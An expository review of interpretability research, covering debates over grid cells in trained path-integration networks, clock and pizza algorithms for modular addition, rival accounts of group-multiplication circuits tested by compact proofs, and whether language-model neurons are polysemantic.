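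Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that the theory describes the structure of the targets rather than path integration. They also disputed how well it predicts what networks learn. For centre-surround targets with adjustable heights, the theory predicts grids only within a narrow range. No grids appeared outside that range, as predicted, but most networks inside it also failed to form them. Only one of 1,086 runs succeeded, and two other runs with the same settings but different random starting weights scored poorly.

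The groups also disagreed about how sensitive the result was to σ. Schaeffer's team had found that grids appeared at a width of 12 centimetres but much less often at 11 or 13. The reply showed good results at widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, using networks with 4,096 hidden units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer and his colleagues repeated their sweep with the larger networks, from 8 to 20 centimetres, and again found strong sensitivity. A test confined to 11 to 13 centimetres can show that σ can vary slightly without losing the grids, but not that training generally produces them.

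Sorscher's group and Schaeffer and colleagues also disagreed about Gaussian targets. Sorscher's group released code in which such targets produced square lattices, using a more complicated network that randomly switched off half of the relevant units during training. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the lattices disappeared when they lowered this dropout rate, lowered the learning rate or changed the training algorithm, although the networks could still path integrate. In a separate sweep of Gaussian widths from 5 to 50 centimetres, grid scores were generally no better than those of the control, smoothed noise.

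The two sides are closer on the central point than the titles of their papers suggest. In the summary of their 2023 paper, Sorscher and colleagues call both non-negative firing and centre-surround outputs essential, so both groups accept that path integration alone does not produce hexagonal grids. They also agree that the basic model yields only one module. They still dispute whether the extra conditions are natural for a brain. Sorscher's group interprets the surround as grid cells exciting the place cells for the animal's current position and inhibiting those for nearby positions. Schaeffer and his colleagues reply that place cells show no such inhibitory surround.

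### Evidence beyond the shape of the maps

Sorscher's networks also resemble the brain in other ways. Their activity can hold a position steady while the simulated animal stands still, and the stable patterns approximately form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Recordings from biological grid cells have the same shape. The researchers did not build the torus in directly, but as evidence it is not entirely independent of the grid pattern. If many units share one repeating lattice, their joint activity must also repeat as the animal moves along the lattice's directions, which produces a torus. The ability to hold a position without any input is more informative about how the network works.

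In 2021 Aran Nayebi and co-workers, several of them from Sorscher's group, added another argument by reporting that such networks explained activity in the mouse entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspected that the method favored networks with varied activity. It predicts each recorded cell's activity from a weighted sum of a network's units, and more varied units make a good match easier to find, whether or not any unit does the same job as the cell. They compared five network designs and found that those with more varied activity predicted the mouse data better, though they cautioned that this was not yet strong evidence.

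Researchers can test whether a network's grid units help it to navigate by removing them. Mikkel Lepperød and co-workers did this in *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not grid cells are responsible for path integration* (2023). Their network could navigate without the units that had high grid scores, but relied on other units whose joint activity formed a torus. So a unit may look like a grid cell without doing the job that researchers attribute to it by comparison with the brain.

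Biological grid cells may still contribute to path integration despite these results. Disrupting grid cells in animals impairs path integration, although the interventions also affect other cells. Dorrell and Whittington's *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* surveys theories about what grid cells are for. In 2026, reviewers objected that the survey overstated this evidence. One noted that grids become less regular in large or three-dimensional spaces, where animals can still path integrate to some extent. Dorrell and Whittington agreed to tone down their claims but still think the combined evidence favours path integration.

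They argue that the task, path integration, leads to a single module when combined with an efficient code for space, and that several modules require a further, nonlinear objective. In 2023, Schaeffer's group had similarly trained networks to path integrate and to keep the codes for different places well separated. These networks developed several modules without being given any place-cell targets. This approach removes the suspect place-cell targets, but the researchers again chose the objectives knowing what grid cells look like.

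A 2025 result counts in favour of Sorscher's model. William Redman and co-workers found that grid cells within one module differ slightly in spacing and orientation, though theorists had usually treated them as identical. According to a reviewer of Dorrell and Whittington's work, Sorscher's networks produce variation that loosely matches the recordings. The modellers chose their target to obtain hexagons, but there is no sign that they chose it to obtain these small irregularities, so their choices are less likely to explain the match. The evidence would be stronger if the match held across many settings.

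### What a sweep can show

In the same reviews, one reviewer returned to Schaeffer's critique, objecting that Sorscher's group and others had tried to find the purpose of grid cells while also searching for the settings that produce them, which encourages modellers to adjust the settings until grids appear. Dorrell and Whittington replied that they had never found the criticism as damning as Schaeffer's team did. In their view, a theory that works only for certain settings is correct only within that range. They still concluded from the dispute that modellers should "perform parameter sweeps" and explain how the results limit their claims.

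They are right that a narrow range doesn't refute a model. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations also need particular constants, but those came from voltage-clamp experiments, not from a search for values that would produce an impulse. If Sorscher's group had taken the shape and width of their targets from recordings of place cells, whether hexagonal grids appeared would have been a real test. When modellers choose the target because it yields grids, the grids are weak evidence about the brain, since they would have appeared whether or not the brain's grid cells serve path integration.

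A sweep exposes this problem because the modellers record separately whether each network learns the task and whether it develops the unit. The task is a plausible cause if the unit appears in nearly every network that learns it, across different designs, targets and random starting weights. If the unit appears with only one kind of target, the target is the better explanation. The modellers should choose the criterion for a match in advance and also apply it to noise, since smoothed noise gave some surprisingly high grid scores.

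A sweep covers only the choices someone thought to vary. A reader who relied on the papers from Sorscher's group would not have known to test the softmax step, and Schaeffer's team found it because the code was public. A sweep also can't determine which settings the brain shares. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues advise modellers to specify which properties of a network they attribute to the brain. For grid cells, those properties would have to include the inhibitory surround, and neuroscientists could then look for it in the connections between the entorhinal cortex and the hippocampus.

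## The wave patterns inside networks that learn modular addition

Researchers compared grid units with cells in a brain, but they can also check their description of a unit against the network it belongs to. They can read every weight, remove any part and, if the task is small enough, try every possible input. Modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, is one of the most closely studied of these small tasks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2, because five hours after 9 o'clock it is 2 o'clock. Small networks learn this task perfectly, and researchers have worked out much of how the networks do it. But researchers have disagreed about the method, and two groups gave conflicting accounts of the same kind of network on a closely related task.

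### Five waves out of fifty-six

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, as if on a clock with 113 hours. A transformer is the kind of network used in language models, and its "attention" layers combine information from different parts of the input. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon memorized those pairs but did badly on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed success grokking. It suggests that the network had learned a general method, since it could not have memorized answers that were not in its training data.

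The network represents each number from 0 to 112 by 128 learned values in no obvious order, so its method is not obvious from the weights. Nanda and his colleagues applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. On this clock there are 56 possible frequencies, and a wave of frequency k completes k cycles in 113 steps. Only six frequencies had more than negligible strength in the learned values, and the later parts of the network mainly used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

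Waves help because a cosine and a sine together specify an angle, and adding angles wraps around in the same way as adding hours. For each frequency, let w be the angle that corresponds to one hour. The proposed algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the angles wa and wb, stored as cosines and sines.
2. Combine them, using cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and a similar formula for the sine.
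3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and choose the highest.

On a 12-hour clock with w = 30°, the number 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The formula in the second step gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, which is the cosine of 60°. That is the right angle, because 270° + 150° = 420°, or one full turn plus 60°. The scores are then:

| Answer c | 12 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
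|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cos(30° × (14 − c)) | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 |

The highest score is for c = 2. No separate step is needed to subtract 12, since a full turn leaves the cosine unchanged.

On a 113-hour clock, one wave gives the right answer only a tiny lead, with a score of 1 against 0.998 for the best wrong answer. Adding more waves widens the lead. For example, an answer that is 8 too high is almost right on the wave of frequency 14, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of a full turn of 113. But on the wave of frequency 35, it is nearly half a turn off. If the five waves count equally, this answer scores about 1.4 in total, compared with 5 for the right answer.

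### Removing the waves

Nanda and his colleagues tested this account by ablation, removing or replacing parts of the network and measuring the effect on the loss. The loss is close to zero when the network gives nearly all the probability to the right answer, and 4.7 when it guesses evenly among the 113 answers. The intact network's loss was 0.00000024.

| Change | Effect on the loss |
|---|---|
| Replace 433 of the 512 hidden units by formulas with one frequency each | Rises by 3% |
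| Remove everything except the five frequencies from the scores | Falls by 70% |
| Keep only the ten patterns of hidden activity that carry the five waves | Falls by 50% |
| Remove those ten patterns and keep the rest | Rises to 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss greatly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The percentages in the first three rows are changes in a very small number, so they make no practical difference. Those rows and the last one show that the network depends on these waves and almost nothing else.

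The waves also helped explain grokking. Nanda and his colleagues measured how well the network would have done at different points in training with only the five frequencies. This measure began to improve well before the network's performance on new pairs did. The wave method was developing between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, while the network still relied partly on memorized answers. The sudden improvement on new pairs came afterwards, as a penalty on large weights removed what the network had memorized.

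These tests support the first and last steps of the algorithm better than the middle one. A network could store angles as waves and score answers with cos(w(a + b − c)), but add the angles by a different method.

### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained transformers to add on a 59-hour clock. Some had ordinary attention, and others had attention fixed so that both inputs always counted equally. Both kinds could learn the task perfectly, and many networks arranged the numbers in circles.

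Zhong and colleagues call the method that Nanda's team described the clock algorithm. It has to multiply values from one input by values from the other, which attention can do. Their alternative, the pizza algorithm, starts by averaging the inputs' positions on a circle. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 9 and 5 lies towards 7, halfway from the centre to the edge. The midpoint of 12 and 2 lies towards 1. Both pairs add up to 2 on the clock, and the midpoint of every other pair that adds up to 2 is also on the line from 1 to 7. Each answer has its own line, so the network can find the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

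This method fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the answers are 8 and 10. The formula for the scores includes this weakness:

score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is 0.5 for 9 and 5 and zero for opposite numbers. The clock algorithm has only the second factor. A pizza network can still add opposite numbers by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. One such network got 32.8 per cent of pairs right when Zhong and colleagues restricted it to a single circle, and 91.4 per cent with three circles.

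They used three measurements to tell the algorithms apart:

- "Distance irrelevance" runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the right answer's score does not depend on how far apart the inputs are. It was 0.17 for a network with fixed attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention.
- "Gradient symmetricity" compares the effects of slightly moving each of the two inputs. The effects are the same if only the average matters. It was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention.
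- The pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in the scores of the fixed-attention network when it was limited to one circle, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula.

The 75 per cent might have looked like reasonable support for the clock algorithm if nobody had thought of the alternative. The two formulas share a factor, so evidence for one partly supports the other.

When the researchers gradually strengthened the attention, networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks switched later. Some seemed to use both methods at once, and many fitted neither. By a strict measure, only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that solved the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6 and 12 per cent. Other networks placed the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of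 these for later study.

### Two accounts of how networks combine reorderings

Researchers disagreed more sharply about a harder task. Five objects in a row can be reordered in 120 ways. Given two of these reorderings, the network has to find the single reordering that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call a system like this a group and the combining operation multiplication. Clock arithmetic is also a group, but the order of the two inputs doesn't matter there, whereas with reorderings it usually does.

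In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks solve this task with a general version of the clock algorithm. Every reordering can be written as a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined reordering, a scheme called a representation. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. It then scores each answer c by the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, of the matrix for abc⁻¹, where c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer, because abc⁻¹ then changes nothing. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the score in the account by Nanda's team.

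The evidence resembled that for modular addition. In the main network, which had 128 hidden units, the traces from two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the part of the hidden activity that matched the more important matrix product, the loss rose from almost zero to 7.55. When they kept only the scores that their account predicted, the loss fell by 70 per cent.

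Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of network and the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, but found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a simple case where the matrices are 1 and −1. Instead, they found that most hidden units received only a few distinct values. For example, the two inputs to one unit cancel out exactly when the combined reordering moves object 1 to place 5. The reorderings that make that move form a set called a coset. Twenty-five units of this type, one for each pairing of object and place, are enough to identify any reordering.

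This account also passed its tests. Removing the units that did not fit the pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both left it at 100 per cent, as expected if all that matters is whether the inputs cancel. The units normally replace negative numbers with zero, which discards information about whether the inputs cancelled. When Stander and colleagues made the units drop the minus sign instead, the loss, a measure of error, fell. They argue that the matrix account does not predict this.

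Both accounts can match the network's scores because their predictions are much the same. In the most commonly learned representation, the trace for abc⁻¹ equals the number of places in which the right answer and c agree, minus one. If c is right, all five places agree and the trace is 4. The closest wrong answers agree in three places and have a trace of 2. A network that simply counted the matching places would therefore give scores that rise and fall exactly with the trace, without multiplying any matrices, so a correlation between the scores and the trace cannot distinguish between the two methods.

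### A third account

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both accounts were largely right about individual units but did not fully explain how the units work together. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how the hidden units could multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues had explained when a unit's inputs cancel, but many sets of weights would satisfy that condition, including some that would give wrong answers.

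In the third account, the weights come from a small set of vectors that the matrices permute. The most common representation has five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and each reordering of the objects reorders the vectors in the same way. The network needs at least 25 hidden units, one for every ordered pair of vectors. A single unit has this structure exactly when it fits both earlier descriptions.

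The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size, a result that Chughtai and colleagues had reported. According to Wu and colleagues, the smallest suitable set of vectors for the rarer representation has ten members, so it needs 100 units, compared with 25 for the more common one. They had not designed the account to explain this difference, so its success in doing so counts as independent support.

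### Testing an explanation with a proof

Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, which *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) had introduced for transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. If researchers understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it usually gives the right answer without trying every input. The test works as follows:

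1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly, and find the right answer's lead over the best wrong answer.
2. Use the real network's weights to calculate the most by which its differences from the idealized network could reduce that lead.
3. Count an input as proved if the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealized network, and the differences between that network and the real one can reduce the lead by at most 4. The real network must then give the right answer. If the differences could reduce the lead by 12, the real network might still be right, but this test couldn't prove it. The share of inputs that pass the test is a guaranteed minimum for the real network's accuracy.

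Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the reorderings of five objects, which give 14,400 possible input pairs. Their account implies that the idealized network treats all pairs alike, so one pair is enough for the first step.

| Method | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Proof from the coset account | 0% | Not reported |
| Proof from the third account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

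The 50.4 per cent is an average of two very different groups. The proof guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks but gave no guarantee for about half. The researchers inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not follow the account. Some, for instance, lacked units for certain pairs of vectors. All 100 networks fitted both earlier descriptions, so neither had revealed that some worked differently.

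Such a guarantee is stronger evidence than a correlation. A formula can explain 95 per cent of the variance in a network's scores and still predict the wrong answers, if the other 5 per cent matters most where the right answer's lead is small. It can also fit well because a different mechanism produces similar scores. In the proof, everything the explanation leaves out counts as error, and the right answer must win even if that error does as much harm as possible. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is false, because the program calculates the error from the real weights. If the explanation describes the weights badly, the possible error is large and the guarantee is weak.

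Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions by Stander's team on a network that could not have worked the way the coset account describes, and the results went in the same direction as before. The original results were therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have refuted it.

A low guarantee is much weaker evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the coset account contains real discoveries even though its proof guaranteed nothing, and that they may have been too pessimistic when they turned it into a program. A high guarantee does not show that an explanation is the only good one, since another description equally close to the weights would also pass. If both pass, researchers can compare how long the proofs take. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method rewards simplicity as well as accuracy, because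 a simpler explanation allows a shorter proof.

### One algorithm or several?

Later work has tried to unify the different accounts of modular addition. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets smaller clocks replace a large one. On a 12-hour clock, the answer to 9 + 5 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and when divided by 4, and 2 is the only hour for which both are true.

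A 59-hour clock cannot be split exactly, because 59 is prime. But each wave still narrows the possible answers to a group that lie close together on its circle, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of waves needed to give the right answer a clear lead grows only with the logarithm of the clock's size. In their experiments, the number of waves that networks learned grew at about this rate. On a 66-hour clock, which can be split exactly, the networks tended to learn waves that fit the exact divisions.

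This is good evidence for a shared strategy, but the claim is broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that clock and pizza circuits may compute the same features in very different ways. Their description therefore doesn't explain how a network combines two angles, the question Zhong and colleagues had tried to answer.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped the hidden units by frequency and studied the shape formed by each group's inputs over all pairs of numbers. The clock algorithm would produce a circle, while the pizza algorithm would produce a filled disc, because midpoints can lie anywhere inside the circle. They found a disc in networks with either kind of attention, including a clock network downloaded from the earlier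 study. Across 703 trained networks, the two kinds were almost indistinguishable by this method, though the small difference was statistically significant.

If this is right, Zhong and colleagues measured a real difference in the networks' outputs but were wrong to conclude that the first hidden layer works in two different ways. The middle step of the account by Nanda's team, which had the weakest evidence, would also need correcting, but the waves and the formula for the scores would remain. The new result covers only networks with the types of wave and symmetry it assumes, so it does not explain the networks without circles.

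The choice of waves seems to be partly an accident. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks with 512 hidden units on a 23-hour clock. Each unit settled on one frequency, and together the units covered all 11. They proved, for a simplified network, that the frequencies within a unit compete during training. The winner is usually the frequency that is initially strongest and has the best-aligned input and output waves. The random starting weights determine both. A single unit gives an unreliable signal, but the waves in units with the same frequency are shifted by evenly spread amounts, so most of their errors cancel out.

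Chughtai and colleagues had found similar variation with reorderings. Across 50 training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the networks learned different representations and different numbers of them. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory to finite groups in general, but *Math for AI safety* (2026) reports that researchers still find out which representations a network has learned only after training it. Which ones it learns can matter, because networks that do equally well in training may behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

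A researcher who refits one of these networks should therefore expect to find waves again, but not necessarily at the same frequencies. Frequency 14 is a real part of the network that Nanda's team studied, since removing it worsens the network's performance, but another network may solve the same task without it.

### How far the lessons reach

These researchers had advantages that they would lose with a larger network. They could test every input and knew each correct answer. Mathematicians had also worked out the relevant waves and matrices long before, so the researchers knew what to look for. Even so, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to understand one small transformer, and Stander and colleagues found their own project difficult. The latter advise others to "treat proposed neural mechanisms as theories until they have been thoroughly tested".

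The proofs are especially hard to extend. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studied only one-layer transformers and found that small errors with no clear pattern add up until the guarantee becomes weak. A language model has many layers where such errors can accumulate, and most of what it writes has no agreed right answer to prove anything about. Researchers who extract features from language models therefore have to rely mainly on correlations and interventions, which supported two conflicting accounts even in the much simpler case of reorderings.

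## Neurons in language models that respond to unrelated things

Nanda and his colleagues could replace most of the hidden units in their small transformer with formulas because they knew the mathematics of clock addition. Nobody has formulas for most of what a language model does, so researchers often look for what the passages that most activate a neuron have in common. For many neurons, the passages seem unrelated, which persuaded much of the field that single neurons were the wrong thing to study. In late 2026, researchers at the companies Goodfire and Anthropic argued that many of these neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things because they had been described poorly.

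### Reading a neuron from its inputs

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer takes this list as input and adds its output to it. The neurons in this debate are the hidden units of the MLP layers, which process each token's list separately. To interpret a neuron, a researcher runs the model on a large body of text, records how active the neuron is at each token, and reads the passages where it was most active. The researcher, or another language model, then writes a short description of what those passages have in common.

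Some neurons are easy to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in the mid-2010s researchers found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line. Other neurons respond to several unrelated things, and researchers call these polysemantic. Anthropic (2023) described one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, requests sent to websites, and Korean text. A well-known example from image recognition is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

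### More features than neurons

The standard explanation is superposition. A model may need to represent far more features, such as "mentions a dog", than it has neurons, but only a few features apply to any one token. The model can therefore represent each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across several neurons, and these directions can overlap. Nelson Elhage and co-workers studied superposition in 2022 in very small networks, often called toy models.

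In the simplest case, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) include in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a network stores two features in one number. Let a and b be the features' strengths, which are never negative, and let the network store h = a − b. It recovers a by taking h and replacing negative values with zero, and recovers b by doing the same with −h.

| a | b | Stored number h | a recovered | b recovered |
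|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The method fails only when both features are present. If each is present on one token in 100, independently of the other, both are present on one token in 10,000. The recovered values are therefore more accurate overall when the features are rarer. Without the step that removes negative values, even the best readout misses half the variance of each feature.

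Suppose two neurons have to store five features. The network can space the five directions evenly around a circle, 72° apart. When one feature has strength 1, a readout along its own direction gives 1, the two nearest directions give 0.31, and the other two give −0.81. Subtracting 0.31 from every readout and replacing negative values with zero removes the interference, but it also shrinks the true value to 0.69. If the first direction lies along the first neuron, that neuron's activity for the five features is 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so it responds positively to three features that need not be related.

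On this account, many ways of sharing neurons among features would work about equally well, so the one a model learns is nearly arbitrary. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained sparse autoencoders, separate models that rewrite a layer's activity as a sum of a few candidate features. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still described each neuron as contributing to several features, depending on context.

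A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, however. Even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, one neuron can carry the sum of two features and another their difference, like the hidden units in the earlier adding network. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether the features' directions overlap and whether the features can still be recovered.

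Superposition could also be common in one part of a model and rare in another. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. A method that splits a model's weights into components also found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons.

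### How the choice of text changes the description

A neuron can also look simpler than it is. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues warned in 2021 that explanations of neurons change with the data set. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists this among the observations that led researchers away from neurons.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a recent Goodfire paper, describes a neuron that responds mainly to Colorado and has a rare second role involving tornadoes. Suppose that general web text mentions Colorado 30 times as often as tornadoes, while an archive of storm warnings mentions tornadoes 20 times as often as Colorado. If the neuron responds equally strongly to both, 97 per cent of its responses on the web text concern Colorado, and 95 per cent of those in the archive concern tornadoes. A researcher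 who picked 20 of the web responses at random would see no tornado about half the time, and one who used the archive could conclude that the neuron mainly responds to tornadoes.

### The claim that networks are "already clean"

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, helped publish the original evidence for polysemantic neurons in InceptionV1, but in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) he says he now believes that researchers misread it. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. In another well-known example, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

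Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were interpretable, which Cammarata blames on flaws in the network's design and on weak tools. After later improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger networks had separate neurons for specific cars. This is strong evidence against superposition in these networks, because under superposition a shortage of neurons should have made individual neurons respond to unrelated things.

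Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron's role spreads to related things during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two unrelated patterns.

The main figures for language models come from preliminary audits of Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B. Each of its neurons multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate, and the result can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the positive and negative sides of a neuron separately and calls them poles. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. Earlier studies found neurons far less interpretable. In 2023,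 the median neuron in Anthropic's study of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

The models and the tools both changed between 2023 and 2026, so we cannot tell from the comparison how much of the improvement came from better descriptions. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90 per cent figure also depends on what counts as one job and on the audit's cutoff for weak activations. When a neuron for the *Titanic* is only weakly active, the text may concern other voyages or steam engines. Some of its seemingly unrelated responses came just before the word "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text.

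Counting the poles separately also hides one kind of mixture. In the two-feature example above, positive values of h stand for one feature and negative values for the other. An audit would find that each pole represents a single feature, even though h stores two unrelated features in superposition. The 90 per cent figure is therefore compatible with some superposition.

Other researchers had broader objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the leading models work. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how millions of them produce an answer.

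### How many neurons does a prediction need?

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in the companion paper. In this mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many groups of neurons, called experts. For each token, the researchers kept the most strongly active 7.8 per cent of neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

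They then traced which earlier neurons made each neuron active and how later neurons used its output, and grouped its activity into "modes" accordingly. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, although the researchers accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

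- A second model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron, and was right 95 per cent of the time when the alternative was random text.
- Activity simulated from the description repaired 73 per cent of the damage from removing the neuron, measured against the most that the researchers could have repaired. This test covered only strong activity.
- Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a body of 10 billion tokens.

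The second result is the most informative, because it concerns the neuron's role in the model. The first comes from an easy test, since even a vague description can often distinguish relevant text from random text. For example, the description "names of American states" would score well on this test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado.

Other results suggest that models use relatively few neurons at a time. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that descriptions based on neurons were as sparse as those based on sparse autoencoders. About 100 neurons were enough to control how a model matched verbs to their subjects.

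In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), a group posting as inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. In all four families of ordinary (dense) models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed for each token rose.

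| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Explaining a single prediction of the largest Gemma 3 model would mean accounting for hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each had a clear meaning. Goodfire's figure of 7.8 per cent also leaves out an expert that is always switched on. When inneratom-ai included that expert, it found that the model needs about 12 per cent of its active neurons to stay within the same limit.

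The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends one expert only text about chemistry, every neuron there will seem to specialize in chemistry. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard statistical method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai had not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

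None of these sparsity results directly tests whether a neuron has one meaning. A neuron could be active on one token in a thousand, with half of those tokens in citations and half in Korean text.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, studied what neurons output rather than what activates them. Whatever activates a neuron, it adds the same list of numbers, its output vector, to the residual stream, multiplied by its current activity. The context can change only the strength and sign of this contribution.

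One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a smaller relative of the model behind Centaur. It is active when the text describes John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone reading those passages would probably call the neuron polysemantic, and an automated description of what activates it does not mention John. But in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John".

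Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to that fact.

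The researchers interpreted the vectors with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how small changes inside the model affect its later output, averaged over many positions in text. An average can hide differences between contexts, so a vector with one effect in computer code and another in poetry may seem to have a single, vague meaning. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions add so much noise that they spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activity, makes a separate estimate for each group, and then combines the estimates.

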